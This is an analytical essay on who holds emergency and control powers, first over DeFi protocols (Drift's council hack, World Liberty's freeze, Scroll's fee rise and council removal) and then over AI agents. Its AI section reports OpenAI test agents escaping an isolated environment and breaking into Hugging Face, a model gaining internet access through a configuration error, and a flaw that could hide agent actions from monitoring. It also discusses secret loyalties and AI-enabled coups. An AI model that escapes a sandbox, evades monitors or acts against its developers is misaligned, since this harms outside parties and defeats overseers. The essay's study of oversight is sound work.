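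Claims about the overall value of emergency controls are premature without a figure for the standing cost of having them. The Legitimate Intervention Framework reports a median return of about 15 times the cost of an intervention and calls the economic case for emergency powers "overwhelming". It compares the money saved with the cost of operating the controls, which is small. The return would look very different if it included lost trust, mistaken pauses and thefts by people who gained control of the powers.

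Token prices could provide a better estimate. Zhou and colleagues looked at prices after attacks, when investors were reacting to both the theft and the response. A more direct test would compare prices and deposits before and after protocols gained or gave up emergency powers in quiet times. StakeWise's vote to give up its power would be hard to use because it came so soon after a large recovery.

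Protocols can also reduce their losses without giving anyone more power. Zhou and colleagues found that attackers had struck 4.1% of audited protocols and 15.5% of unaudited ones, although they call this a rough approximation. Careful teams are more likely to pay for audits, so the audits probably explain only part of the difference. But even if an audit only halved the chance of an attack, the illustrative protocol with a council would save $0.9 million a year before paying for the audit, three-quarters of what it would gain by handing the council's power to faster keyholders.

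## What happens when the people in control are deceived or act for themselves?

Emergency powers protect users only if the people who hold them understand what they are approving and put users first. In April 2026 an attacker tricked two members of a security council into giving up control of a protocol, which then lost about $285 million. The same month, an investor sued a token issuer that had frozen his holdings, and the team behind a rollup moved to dissolve the council that checked its work.

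### Two signatures at Drift

Drift is a trading and lending protocol on the Solana blockchain. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) explains that Drift's security council could add markets, choose where the protocol got its prices and change its withdrawal limits. Any two of the five members could use these powers, and there was no timelock, so their decisions took effect immediately.

Over several weeks, the attacker got two members to approve harmful transactions in advance, probably by disguising them as routine ones. Approvals on Solana normally expire within about a minute, but a feature for signing early kept these valid until 1 April. The attacker used them to become the protocol's administrator, made the protocol accept a nearly worthless token as valuable collateral, and withdrew real assets in about 12 minutes.

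The theft from Drift did not require a stolen key or a bug. c4lvin (2026), in *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit*, points out that Drift's code worked as its auditors had verified. An administrator could add a market, set the value of its token and lift the withdrawal limits in a single transaction, and the audits did not cover how Drift managed that power. c4lvin estimates that Drift held about $309 million before the theft and lost 92% of it. The security firm QuillAudits puts the holdings at over $550 million, which would make the loss about half.

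The low threshold, the missing delay and the disguised transactions together made this damage possible. Because two approvals were enough, the attacker could ignore the other three members. A delay would have given those three, and anyone else watching, time to notice that the protocol was about to get a new administrator. Drift's team publicly warned users about two hours after the takeover, so even a one-day delay would probably have been long enough. If the two signers had seen clearly what they were approving, they would presumably have refused, whatever the threshold.

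The attacker deceived signers more than once. On 27 March Drift replaced a council member, which cancelled the approvals the attacker had collected. By 30 March, according to BlockSec, the attacker again had enough approvals from the new council. BlockSec suggests that the change may have helped the attacker, because signers expect unusual administrative requests when a council is changing.

It is unclear whether Drift removed an existing delay or never had one. QuillAudits reports that the council moved to its new arrangement on 27 March with a 2-of-5 threshold and no timelock, which fits either possibility. Drift's first statement, quoted in Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026), described a "rapid takeover of Drift's Security Council administrative powers". According to wublock's *Drift Loses $285 Million*, Drift blamed the early signatures together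 with approvals that the attacker had probably obtained by deception, and promised a fuller report. If Drift had dropped a delay just before the theft, that decision would deserve much of the blame, but the attack would have worked the same way if Drift had never had one.

*Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, attributes the theft to North Korean actors who exploited personal trust. c4lvin, writing the day after the theft, thought the long preparation fitted that explanation but held off naming a culprit, partly because the thieves moved the money by different routes than in earlier North Korean thefts.

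Once the money had left Drift, only outsiders could stop it. Much of it was in USDC, which the thieves moved to Ethereum through a service that Circle runs. c4lvin reports that Circle did not freeze those transfers in the hours after the attack, although the head of another Solana company had publicly asked for urgent contact. Critics already objected to Circle's power to freeze money, and others now complained that it had not used that power soon enough.

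### Would a larger council have resisted?

Less than four months later, L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) stated that attackers often use malware and social engineering against multisig signers but had not yet succeeded against security councils. L2BEAT was reviewing the councils of five rollups, which are larger than Drift's and need many more signatures. The statement is wrong if it covers every group called a security council, because Drift used that name for its own group.

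| Rollup | Signatures needed in an emergency | How members get their seats | How they check transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum | 9 of 12 | Token holders elect them | Almost all use their own tools |
| Optimism | 10 of 13, plus the OP Foundation for upgrades | Election | Open-source tools, some for offline devices |
| Celo | 6 of 8, plus the company cLabs for upgrades | No election | Similar to Optimism |
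| Taiko | 7 of 9 | Taiko's team chose them | Few tools |
| Scroll, until June 2026 | 9 of 12 | Scroll's team chose them | Guides and tools from Scroll's team |

The threshold alone makes a large difference. Suppose a trick has a 50% chance of working on each signer, independently of the others. An attacker who tried it on every signer would take over a 2-of-5 council 81% of the time and a 9-of-12 council 7% of the time. The missing delay is not unique to Drift, since Arbitrum's council can also change the rollup's contracts immediately in an emergency, though it has a separate, slower route for ordinary changes.

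Members' skills probably matter too. L2BEAT observes that in most councils at least one person seems to check each proposal in some depth. To block a proposal on a 9-of-12 council, a sceptic has to persuade three others to refuse, so a careful member is much more useful if the council discusses proposals before signing. At Drift, even three careful members could not have helped if the attacker approached only the other two.

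Scroll's council offers some evidence that checking works. Members often found typing errors and bugs in the instructions that Scroll's engineers gave them, and L2BEAT once found a wrongly assigned permission that the engineers had to correct. But these were honest mistakes, which are easier to find than something an attacker has hidden. Members also relied on tools supplied by the team. L2BEAT thinks the tools led more members to check, because auditing a tool takes less time than building one, but it accepts that members could not simply trust what the team supplied. Anyone who tampered with a tool could have misled every member who used it without auditing it.

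Careful checking also takes time. L2BEAT reports that Arbitrum's council takes at least 24 hours on average to act, and warns that an attacker could invent an emergency to rush members into signing. Three months later, the council seized the stolen Binance assets about four hours after the theft began. It had used the method before, which presumably made checking quicker. But showing that it can sign within hours also makes an impostor's demand for a quick signature more believable.

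The councils' clean record is weak evidence by itself. Even if each of the five had a 5% chance of being taken over each year, there would be a nearly 50% chance of no takeovers in three years. L2BEAT also doesn't report how many attempts failed, so a council that nobody had seriously tried to deceive would have the same record as one that had resisted every attack. The higher thresholds probably explain much of the difference from Drift, but these cases don't show how much the members' expertise adds.

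### World Liberty's blacklist

In September 2025, World Liberty Financial froze tokens belonging to Justin Sun, the founder of the blockchain Tron and an investor in World Liberty's own token, WLFI. World Liberty, the Trump-linked token issuer that later froze some of the money stolen from Binance, could use this power without tricking anyone, but its reasons for using it are disputed. *World Liberty Financial Blacklists Justin Sun’s Wallet Amid WLFI Token Controversy* (Shahid, 2025) reports that the freeze covered 540 million tokens that Sun could trade and 2.4 billion that were still locked.

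Sun sued World Liberty in April 2026. According to DL News, he claims the company quietly upgraded the token's contract shortly before holders could first sell, giving itself the power to block transfers. He also alleges that World Liberty sorted addresses into at least 19 categories with different restrictions, and that his was the only address in a category with a total freeze. When the freeze began, he protested his innocence and objected to "unilateral actions that freeze investor assets", according to The Block's *'I am innocent'*.

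World Liberty gives a very different account. At the time of the freeze, it announced that it had frozen 272 wallets and said it believed an exchange, which it did not name, had been selling users' tokens to push down the price. By April 2026, according to MEXC (2026), it was describing the blacklist as a standard security measure against malicious activity and claiming to have contracts and evidence of misconduct. The next month it sued Sun for defamation. Bloomberg's *Trump-Linked World Liberty Sues Justin Sun for Defamation* (2026) reports that the lawsuit accuses him of improper transfers, buying tokens for people he did not disclose, and shorting WLFI (betting that its price would fall).

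Both descriptions of the blacklist could be true, since World Liberty may have restricted 272 wallets and still treated Sun the most harshly. Neither description explains why World Liberty acted. If Sun had broken an agreement and was about to sell, World Liberty had a good reason to act before he could, much as Arbitrum's council did before the thief moved the stolen ether. Freezing his locked tokens is harder to justify as urgent because he could not sell them yet, although blocking an address may affect everything in it.

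But World Liberty was deciding a dispute in which it had a stake. It issued the token whose price it said someone was suppressing, and it froze the holdings of Sun, an investor with whom it was in conflict. Arbitrum's council, by contrast, had no obvious claim to the ether it seized, and Binance went to court for its freezing order. World Liberty could freeze Sun's holdings first and leave him to go to court. Even if it was right about him, other holders now know that the company could freeze their holdings after a disagreement.

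Requiring more people at World Liberty to approve a freeze would do little about this if they all worked for the company or held large amounts of WLFI. Approval from outsiders would be a better check. Coinbase, for example, needs the agreement of at least eight of eleven outside members for any upgrade to Base, the rollup it launched. Outsiders can have interests of their own, but they are less likely to share the company's.

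### Scroll raises its fees

Scroll's team could raise fees without asking its security council. Users' fees partly cover the cost of posting transaction data to Ethereum. The rollup calculates that charge from Ethereum's current prices and two multipliers, which the team could change through its own multisig. Scroll's *Proposal* for a 2025 upgrade had already explained that changing fee settings did not require a protocol upgrade.

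From 31 March 2026, Scroll's team raised its L1 fee multipliers six times in six days, to 1,280 times their original level. According to L2BEAT's analysis, reported by yyctrader in *Scroll Users Paid $50K in Excess Fees After Team Cranked L1 Fees*, users paid more than $50,000 for about 139,000 transactions that would otherwise have cost $280 in total. On 9 April the team cut the multipliers by a factor of 160, leaving them at eight times their original level.

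Automated programs paid most of the excess. About $35,000 came from programs belonging to EtherFi, whose payment accounts had been Scroll's main source of fees and were moving to the rival rollup OP Mainnet. This looks like a team charging a departing customer more, especially since Scroll uses fees to cover its operating costs. But Scroll's own software also paid about $5,200, and the developer who first noticed the increase wondered whether Scroll was ending a subsidy. The final level, eight times the old one, fits the end of a subsidy better than the peak does. Scroll had not commented when yyctrader's article appeared, so its reasons remain uncertain.

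L2BEAT points out that the council was formally responsible for protecting users from abuse but had neither the task of monitoring fees nor the tools to do so. The council could presumably have used an emergency upgrade to take the multipliers away from the team, but only if it had known about the increase. Its twelve independent, technically skilled members had been checking new code carefully, but those checks did not cover the way the team changed the price of using the rollup.

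### Scroll ends its council

The following Monday, Scroll's *Governance Update* (2026) proposed dissolving the council and giving its powers to a multisig called Scroll Admin. Scroll argued that the council cost too much for how little it had done in recent quarters, and that the protocol was mature and well audited. It promised to look for a new kind of council suited to "current market conditions". The Block's *Scroll DAO Foundation to step back from daily operations* reports that in September 2025 Scroll had reassured users that the council would continue to carry out upgrades.

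The cost was probably a real problem, because a council's fixed costs weigh more heavily on a small rollup. *Scroll Moves to Cut Security Council and Trim DAO as Struggles Mount* (yyctrader, 2026) puts the money on Scroll at $24 million, down 96% from its peak in October 2024. But a council that deters abuse may rarely need to act, so how often it acts is a poor measure of its value. Scroll's council had also acted more recently than the argument implies. *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2026-02-23* (Scroll Security Council, 2026) describes a fix the council deployed seven weeks earlier for a bug that could have stopped the rollup from finalising transactions. Scroll's engineers wrote the fix and could have deployed it alone if they had held the power, so the council contributed an independent check before deployment.

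Delegates in Scroll's DAO accepted parts of the financial case but asked who would hold the new keys, how many signatures would be needed, and whether any signer would be independent of the Scroll Foundation. One asked why Scroll had not considered a cheaper council. Several noticed that the "proposal" did not seem to involve a vote. A vote would have put pressure on the team but could not have stopped the change by itself. According to L2BEAT's *Scroll*, the DAO's on-chain votes contain no instructions that the code carries out, so they only record what token holders think.

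The members could have stopped it, since Scroll acknowledged that it needed the council's support and four refusals would have been enough under the 9-of-12 rule. But the members were chosen by Scroll's team, not elected by users who might have expected them to resist. They may also have agreed that a shrinking rollup could no longer afford them. For about a year L2BEAT and others had treated the council as a check on the team, but the team could decide whether to keep paying for it.

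On 1 June a 3-of-4 team multisig took over the council's powers, and L2BEAT moved Scroll down to Stage 0. Three people can now change the rollup's core contracts immediately, and users have no guaranteed time to leave first. L2BEAT objected that because the council served users, the DAO should have voted on its removal, with at least 30 days' delay. There is no sign that the team has misused its new power, but users depend on a team that raised their fees without warning two months earlier.

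A council can also stay in power after its term ends. Optimism holds elections for its council, but its code does not enforce the results, so the sitting members have to approve their own replacements. If they refused to leave, voters could struggle to remove them. By contrast, Scroll's team could end a council that users might have wanted to keep.

### What would more signers have changed?

The case for adding signers is strongest when the danger is a stolen key, which none of these disputes involved.

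| Problem | Would more required signatures help? |
|---|---|
| A thief steals one key | Yes. A second required signature already makes one key useless on its own |
| An attacker deceives signers, as at Drift | Yes, if the attacker has to fool each one separately, but much less if they all trust the same screen, tool or colleague |
| Signers gain from misusing the power, as Sun alleges of World Liberty | Only if the added signers do not share that gain |
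| Someone else holds the power, as with Scroll's fees | No, because the signers have no say |
| The operator wants to remove the council, as at Scroll | Yes, if removal needs the council's approval and enough members are willing to refuse |

A higher threshold would make it easier to block a council's removal, but also easier to block urgent repairs. It would not give members who owe their seats to the operator any reason to defy the operator.

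## Who controls AI agents, and what could they do with that control?

Anyone could have checked the blockchain and seen that two signatures were enough to control Drift. Users of an AI agent can rarely look up anything similar. Several companies can watch, stop or change the agent, and each decides privately how many of its employees must agree first.

### Six parties to one booking

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon. A developer trained the model behind the agent, and a cloud provider runs the computers it needs. A deploying company connects the model to a browser and a payment card and offers it to the public. Outside services, in this case the airline and the card company, have to accept the booking. Some researchers would add a sixth kind of party, a registry that records who is responsible for each agent. One company often has several of these roles.

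| Party | What it can see | What it can stop or change | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Everything sent to the model, if it hosts the model itself | It can retrain the model, change its instructions or refuse service | Courts and regulators |
| Cloud provider | How much computing each customer uses, and possibly what for | It can switch off the computers | Courts, though a customer can move elsewhere |
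| Deploying company | The user's instructions and everything the agent does | It can block an action, take away a tool or shut the agent down | The developer or cloud provider, by cutting it off |
| Tool or payment platform | The requests that reach its own service | It can refuse the agent or close the user's account | Courts and, for banks, regulators |
| Identity registry (mostly still a proposal) | Which agents exist and who answers for them | It can refuse or cancel an identity | A court or regulator, in one proposal |
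| User | Whatever the deploying company chooses to show | They can cancel the task or withdraw permission | Any of the others can refuse to carry out the user's wishes |

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) describes what each party in this chain can see. The deployer can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, though it may choose not to record them. The airline sees only the requests made to its own website. If the agent compared prices at twelve honest airlines and then sent the user's passport number to a fraudulent one, none of the twelve would notice.

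The booking needs every party's cooperation, so each party has a veto. If each of the other five parties independently refused 1% of legitimate bookings, about 5% of legitimate bookings would fail. A company that was developer, cloud provider and payment platform at once could prevent most of these refusals for its own agent. Users would probably welcome that, but one company would then have powers that are now spread across several.

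Changing what the agent does involves far fewer parties than completing a booking. The developer can retrain the model for all its customers at once, and a user might notice only a slightly different choice of flights. Chan and colleagues warn that agents could subtly benefit their developers, much as large online platforms favour their own products. An agent that preferred airlines that had a deal with its developer would still book a flight to Lisbon, so few users would have reason to complain.

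### The deploying company's rules

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that a company could use to control its agents action by action. The software intercepts each action before it happens and reduces it to three parts: the actor, the operation and its target. A separate program compares these with the company's rules and permits or blocks the action. The model takes no part in this decision, so an attacker can't get around the rules just by persuading the model to ignore them.

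The program blocks any action that the rules do not expressly permit. It also blocks an action if the program fails or takes too long. This puts safety ahead of liveness, because a fault in the program prevents the agent from causing harm but also stops it from doing its job.

The rules can include exceptions. In one example, no agent may export regulated data unless it presents a credential from the company's compliance authority. The rule names the issuer whose credentials count, so whoever can edit the rule could name a different issuer and therefore has more power than the compliance authority. The prototype logs which version of the rules applied to each decision, which would help an investigator discover such a change. But Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the log is not tamper-evident, so someone with enough access might be able to alter it too.

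Companies may also loosen their rules without anyone deciding to. Joshi and colleagues cite a pattern from financial services, where firms introduce an agent to advise staff and then gradually remove the steps where a person must confirm its actions. The agent ends up acting by itself under controls designed for a cautious trial. When someone challenges a decision, one team is responsible for the model, another for the computers and a third for the rules, and none of them can work out who authorised the decision. To customers, the company appears to have complete control over the agent, even though it may be hard to find anyone inside the company who is in charge of it.

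### Platforms can turn away a user's agent

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing laws and terms of service give online platforms almost unlimited discretion to block agents, and that platforms often do so in secret. Platforms have some good reasons to block agents, since automated visitors can overload a website and some disguise themselves as people. In 2000 an American court stopped an auction aggregator whose program accounted for about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic.

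However, a shop that earns money from advertising also has a reason to block an agent that ignores the adverts and compares prices elsewhere. *Delegation Rights* (2026) points out that a blanket ban on agents may protect a platform from a new intermediary between it and its users. The user gets the same refusal whatever the shop's motive, and may never learn it.

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that could shop on Amazon's site for users. According to Pattison and colleagues, the preliminary injunction in that case points towards a standard under which an agent needs permission from the platform as well as the user. The injunction is not a final judgment, but if the standard survives, a platform will be able to block software that its customers use to access their own accounts.

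Pattison and colleagues would instead let people use an agent wherever they could act themselves. Platforms could restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm, and would have to use the least restrictive means and disclose how they treat agents. In return, agents would identify themselves and the people they act for. This seems a fair exchange between users and platforms, but it gives new power to whoever decides which identities are valid.

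### Identifiers

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's requests that shows an agent is involved, and sometimes which agent it is and who is responsible for it. If an agent ran a financial scam, a regulator could use the label to find the deployer and ask it to investigate or shut the agent down.

Once banks and shops refuse agents without a label, whoever issues the labels decides which agents can do business. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues worry that useful services might accept only agents from certified deployers. Users would then face strong pressure to choose those deployers, even if they kept excessive records or their agents worked badly in the user's language. Governments could also pressure the deployers, and a market with only a few deployers would be more vulnerable if one failed.

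Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, write that a dominant company could shut out competitors by running an identity system that does not recognise theirs. They compare this to a restaurant that can't transfer its profile from Yelp to Google. Users would also struggle to leave a bad system, because anyone who left alone would lose contact with everyone still using it.

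A gatekeeper can have this power without protecting anyone. TRUSTe, later TrustARC, certified websites' privacy policies, but Chan and colleagues (2025) cite research that found the company often made no checks. Another study they cite found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one, presumably because dubious sites had more to gain from looking respectable.

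Nobody yet holds this position for AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the technical standards for digital credentials are mature, but that no issuer is widely trusted and no single operator has the standing to become one. It proposes independent registries whose operators owe duties to a court or regulator. Someone whose agent was wrongly refused could then appeal, though the state could also obtain the registry's records more easily. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that no technical standard covers the whole process of delegating a task to an agent, so the rules for such a registry are still open to debate.

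*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents without registering them all. An investigator plants a distinctive phrase or idea in material that the agent will read, and the company that provides the agent searches for that phrase or idea to find the owner. Users can stay anonymous until something goes wrong. But the provider presumably has to keep searchable records, and the method doesn't work if an agent has no provider.

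### Logs, monitoring and shutdown

A log of what an AI agent did can show how an accident happened, but it also gives whoever keeps it data about the agent's user. Chan and colleagues explain that some harms take so long to appear that companies would have to keep logs well after the agent has stopped running. An agent that reads someone's email, pays their bills and books their medical appointments leaves a record of that person's life. Spying on people through their agents may be easier than spying on them directly, because all of this information passes through one company.

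The 2024 paper discusses asking cloud providers to check on agents that their customers run. According to the paper, a handful of companies dominate cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. It suggests limiting how much data each party can see, and sometimes requiring an independent adjudicator to approve access to a named person's records.

Real-time monitoring mainly gives whoever runs it a veto, because software checks what the agent is doing and can block it immediately. It doesn't necessarily store anything, so it is better for privacy than a log, but it can miss problems that only appear across many agents. For example, ten agents that each raise a price by 3% may look innocent when checked one at a time. To discover that they are colluding, someone has to combine information about all ten, and that person then sees much more than any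 single user's deployer would.

The power to shut down agents is a veto that requires hardly any data, and its scope matters as much as on a blockchain. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes separate channels for agents, so that a website could stop all agents during an attack while people kept using the site. Stopping a single agent is less disruptive, but an agent can create others to do parts of its work, and there is no reliable way to find them all.

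The same paper discusses rollbacks, which undo what an agent has done. A bank can protect a user by reversing a mistaken payment, but the recipient may already have sent the goods. Easy reversals could also make developers less careful, since someone else would bear part of the losses from their mistakes.

To limit the concentration of power, Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 starting with voluntary standards and free tools that let people label their own agents. They also suggested requiring identifiers only for high-risk services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens. This last idea is the most useful, because the issuer of identities would have no control over everyday tasks such as booking a flight.

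### Models that nobody can recall

These measures work best when a company runs the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer can't see what a copy does, correct it or switch it off. The developer can release a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and users can retrain their copies to remove safeguards.

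Open-weight models resemble Balancer's older pools, which nobody could pause after the power to do so expired. But everyone could see where those pools were and how much money was left in them, whereas nobody knows how many copies of an open-weight model exist. Each owner can also alter their own copy, so there is no single flaw to fix.

This independence is valuable to users. People who rejected Ethereum's fork in 2016 kept a working system. Similarly, someone with their own copy of a model can keep using it when the developer raises its prices, changes the model's behaviour or closes accounts. A user of a hosted agent can switch to another company but can't keep the old agent.

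Some control remains after a model's weights are public. Running thousands of agents takes a lot of computing power, which a cloud provider would notice, and banks and shops can still refuse to deal with them. A single agent on someone's own computer is much harder to control. Chan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that no intermediary can monitor such an agent, and suggest collecting reports from those who deal with it. Pattison and colleagues describe agents that already work through the user's logged-in browser, so a website may not be able to tell them from the user.

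One response would be to check people instead. In 2024 Chan and colleagues raised the possibility of requiring proof of human identity for high-risk actions, while noting that agents might forge or steal documents. If websites also demanded proof for ordinary purchases, an effort to control agents would give someone a record of what each person does online. Open-weight models could therefore indirectly increase the power of those who check identities, even though they reduce their developers' power.

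### Why watching is not always enough

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) compares AI agents with human ones, such as brokers and company managers. Someone who delegates work usually knows less about it than the person doing it. The standard remedies are to monitor the work, reward good performance and penalise misconduct. Kolt argues that these may fail for AI agents because nobody can fully interpret their decisions or match their speed and scale. For example, a commission gives a broker a reason to find a good price, but it is not clear what incentive would work for software.

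*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the developer Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. The agent found suppliers and stocked drinks that employees wanted, but it lost money. It repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, where a second AI agent acted as chief executive, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

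A system that checked each sale separately might well have approved most of them, since a shop can have good reasons to offer a discount. The problem was the pattern across the sales, which an inspector visiting at the end of the month would have seen only after the money was gone.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to supervise agents or intervene in what they do. They also argue that disclosure by the model's provider would not solve the problem, because responsibility is split among too many companies. If so, effective oversight has to be continuous, and only the companies that run the agents observe them continuously. Regulators would have to either collect much more data to monitor the agents themselves or rely on what the companies tell them.

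### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models, according to profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got online by exploiting flaws they found in OpenAI's own systems. They apparently targeted Hugging Face because they expected to find information there that would help them with the tests, and they accessed a limited set of data and several accounts.

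OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so it had nearly every power in the table of control points. But Hugging Face reported the attack first, and OpenAI identified its models as responsible a few days later. The incident is a strong argument for better control over agents. It also shows that the power to stop an agent is little use to a company that does not know what the agent is doing.

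Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters, and later let individual projects resume after review. In August the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

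OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Software now examines a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of one) and passes anything worrying to automated investigators, which check what the model did with its tools and whether it tried to get around its safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false.

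Pausing when in doubt is a good rule, because nobody has to persuade anyone else before the agent stops. But the two half-hours add up to an hour, and a fast agent could do a lot in that time. The monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing OpenAI uses for the monitored models. A company with less money, or more faith in its models, might decide not to pay for it.

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. It announced this on 23 October, so the public had no opportunity to object before training resumed.

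The day before that announcement, two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

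The pauses are good evidence that a company will sometimes stop profitable work for safety, because they were expensive and OpenAI could have continued. But OpenAI also decided when its own repairs were good enough. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and none of them had a say in whether training should resume. OpenAI's position was like that of Balancer's team if the team could pause and restart both its own pools and a program that might attack other people's.

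### Can outsiders compel anything?

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Kumari's *US AI accord* lists the agreement's four layers: each company monitors its models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an independent outside auditor to check it again, and sends the reports to an independent board committee.

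Three of the four layers are inside the company, so they are not independent checks on it. The accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to set standards. A company that disliked an auditor's conclusions could presumably choose a different auditor next time. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the president called the arrangement "self-policing". His June order had created a way for the government to examine advanced models before their release, but participation was also voluntary.

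On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether tough tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

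Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. These terms let OpenAI protect confidential information but make it harder to hide unfavourable findings completely.

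thezvi praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of a pledge that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September. Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Under the agreements, assessors get the access that OpenAI considers each evaluation to need. An employee might come across a problem that nobody had thought to evaluate, which is less likely for someone whose access depends on the question they came to answer.

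None of the published terms lets an assessor stop anything. If Apollo found in its third week that a model was evading its safeguards, it could tell OpenAI and eventually the public, and customers, investors or legislators might then put pressure on the company. But no assessor has the equivalent of a multisig signer's vote, so OpenAI can continue whatever the four assessors say, unless a statute or court order applies. Apollo also depends on OpenAI for access and future invitations, much as outside reviewers of a blockchain protocol depend on its engineers.

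### Entrenchment or catastrophe?

Giving outsiders the power to stop a developer has its own dangers. A government could use that power to punish a company that criticised it, to favour a competitor, or to demand the model for itself. Whether such a power is worth creating depends partly on whether a disaster caused by an unchecked developer seems more likely than one caused by a government abusing the power.

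*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. People trying to seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and other workers, who can refuse orders or warn the public. AI systems that did the same work might obey one leader without question. Someone could also train a model to have a secret loyalty that its other users would not detect, or keep the most capable models for a small group. A government that controlled the leading models in the name of safety would be well placed to do all of this, as would the head of an AI company.

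Vitalik Buterin shares the concern about small groups. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he supports technology that makes defence easier than attack, such as better vaccines and more secure software. People can use these without anyone first deciding who is dangerous. He is also open to some central control. In 2025 he suggested that large AI computers might run only while three international bodies kept signing their approval. Any one body could stop the computers, but it would have to stop every computer at once, so nobody could use the power to favour a particular company.

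Nick Bostrom describes the opposite danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would want to use one, and ordinary policing would not stop them all. If some future technology is like this, civilisation will probably be devastated unless it becomes much better at preventing such acts. Bostrom considers constant surveillance of everyone as one possible solution, though he accepts that it could help a tyrant. An AI agent that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would pose the kind of danger he describes.

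Another argument for oversight is that it can limit concentrated power, which opponents of oversight also fear. If one developer has much better models than everyone else and nobody can restrain it, that developer makes the important decisions by default. OpenAI's pauses are a mild example, since the company alone decided when to take a risk that affected many others. Weak oversight spreads power only if capable models are already widely available.

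*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely distributed AI is automatically safe, and that concentration alone does not prove that people will permanently lose power. A convincing argument that they will would also have to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correcting it fail. The same standard is reasonable for claims about catastrophe, since proving that a dangerous capability exists does not prove that defences against it will fail.

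The two sides disagree partly about whether defence can keep up with attack. If it can, Buterin's approach avoids most of the need for surveillance. Events in 2026 provide evidence for both views. In July, OpenAI's agents got through the defences of two technically skilled organisations. A few months later, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's developers released updated versions after OpenAI disclosed the flaw. Defenders benefited because OpenAI chose to tell them, which someone with an equally capable open-weight model might not do.

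They also disagree about whether anyone can control the overseers. Bostrom's argument is much more attractive if courts, elections and a free press can still remove people who abuse surveillance. Davidson and his co-authors give a reason to doubt that they can, because those institutions rely on people who can refuse to cooperate, and AI could make such people unnecessary. On their view, AI makes oversight more urgent but also easier to abuse.

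People also disagree about which mistake would be easier to correct. A catastrophe that killed most people would be permanent. A government that used AI to entrench itself might last a very long time, but earlier dictatorships have collapsed, and some people think this one would too. Others think an AI police force that never tires or changes sides would remove the usual causes of collapse. No historical record could settle this disagreement.

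For hosted models, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Davidson and his co-authors want outsiders to check AI systems for secret loyalties, which would require more oversight of developers. An assessor such as Apollo can inspect a model and publish its findings but can't give the model orders, so it makes a coup harder and is unlikely to lead one itself. Even the power to halt training would be much less useful to a would-be dictator than the power to direct the model.

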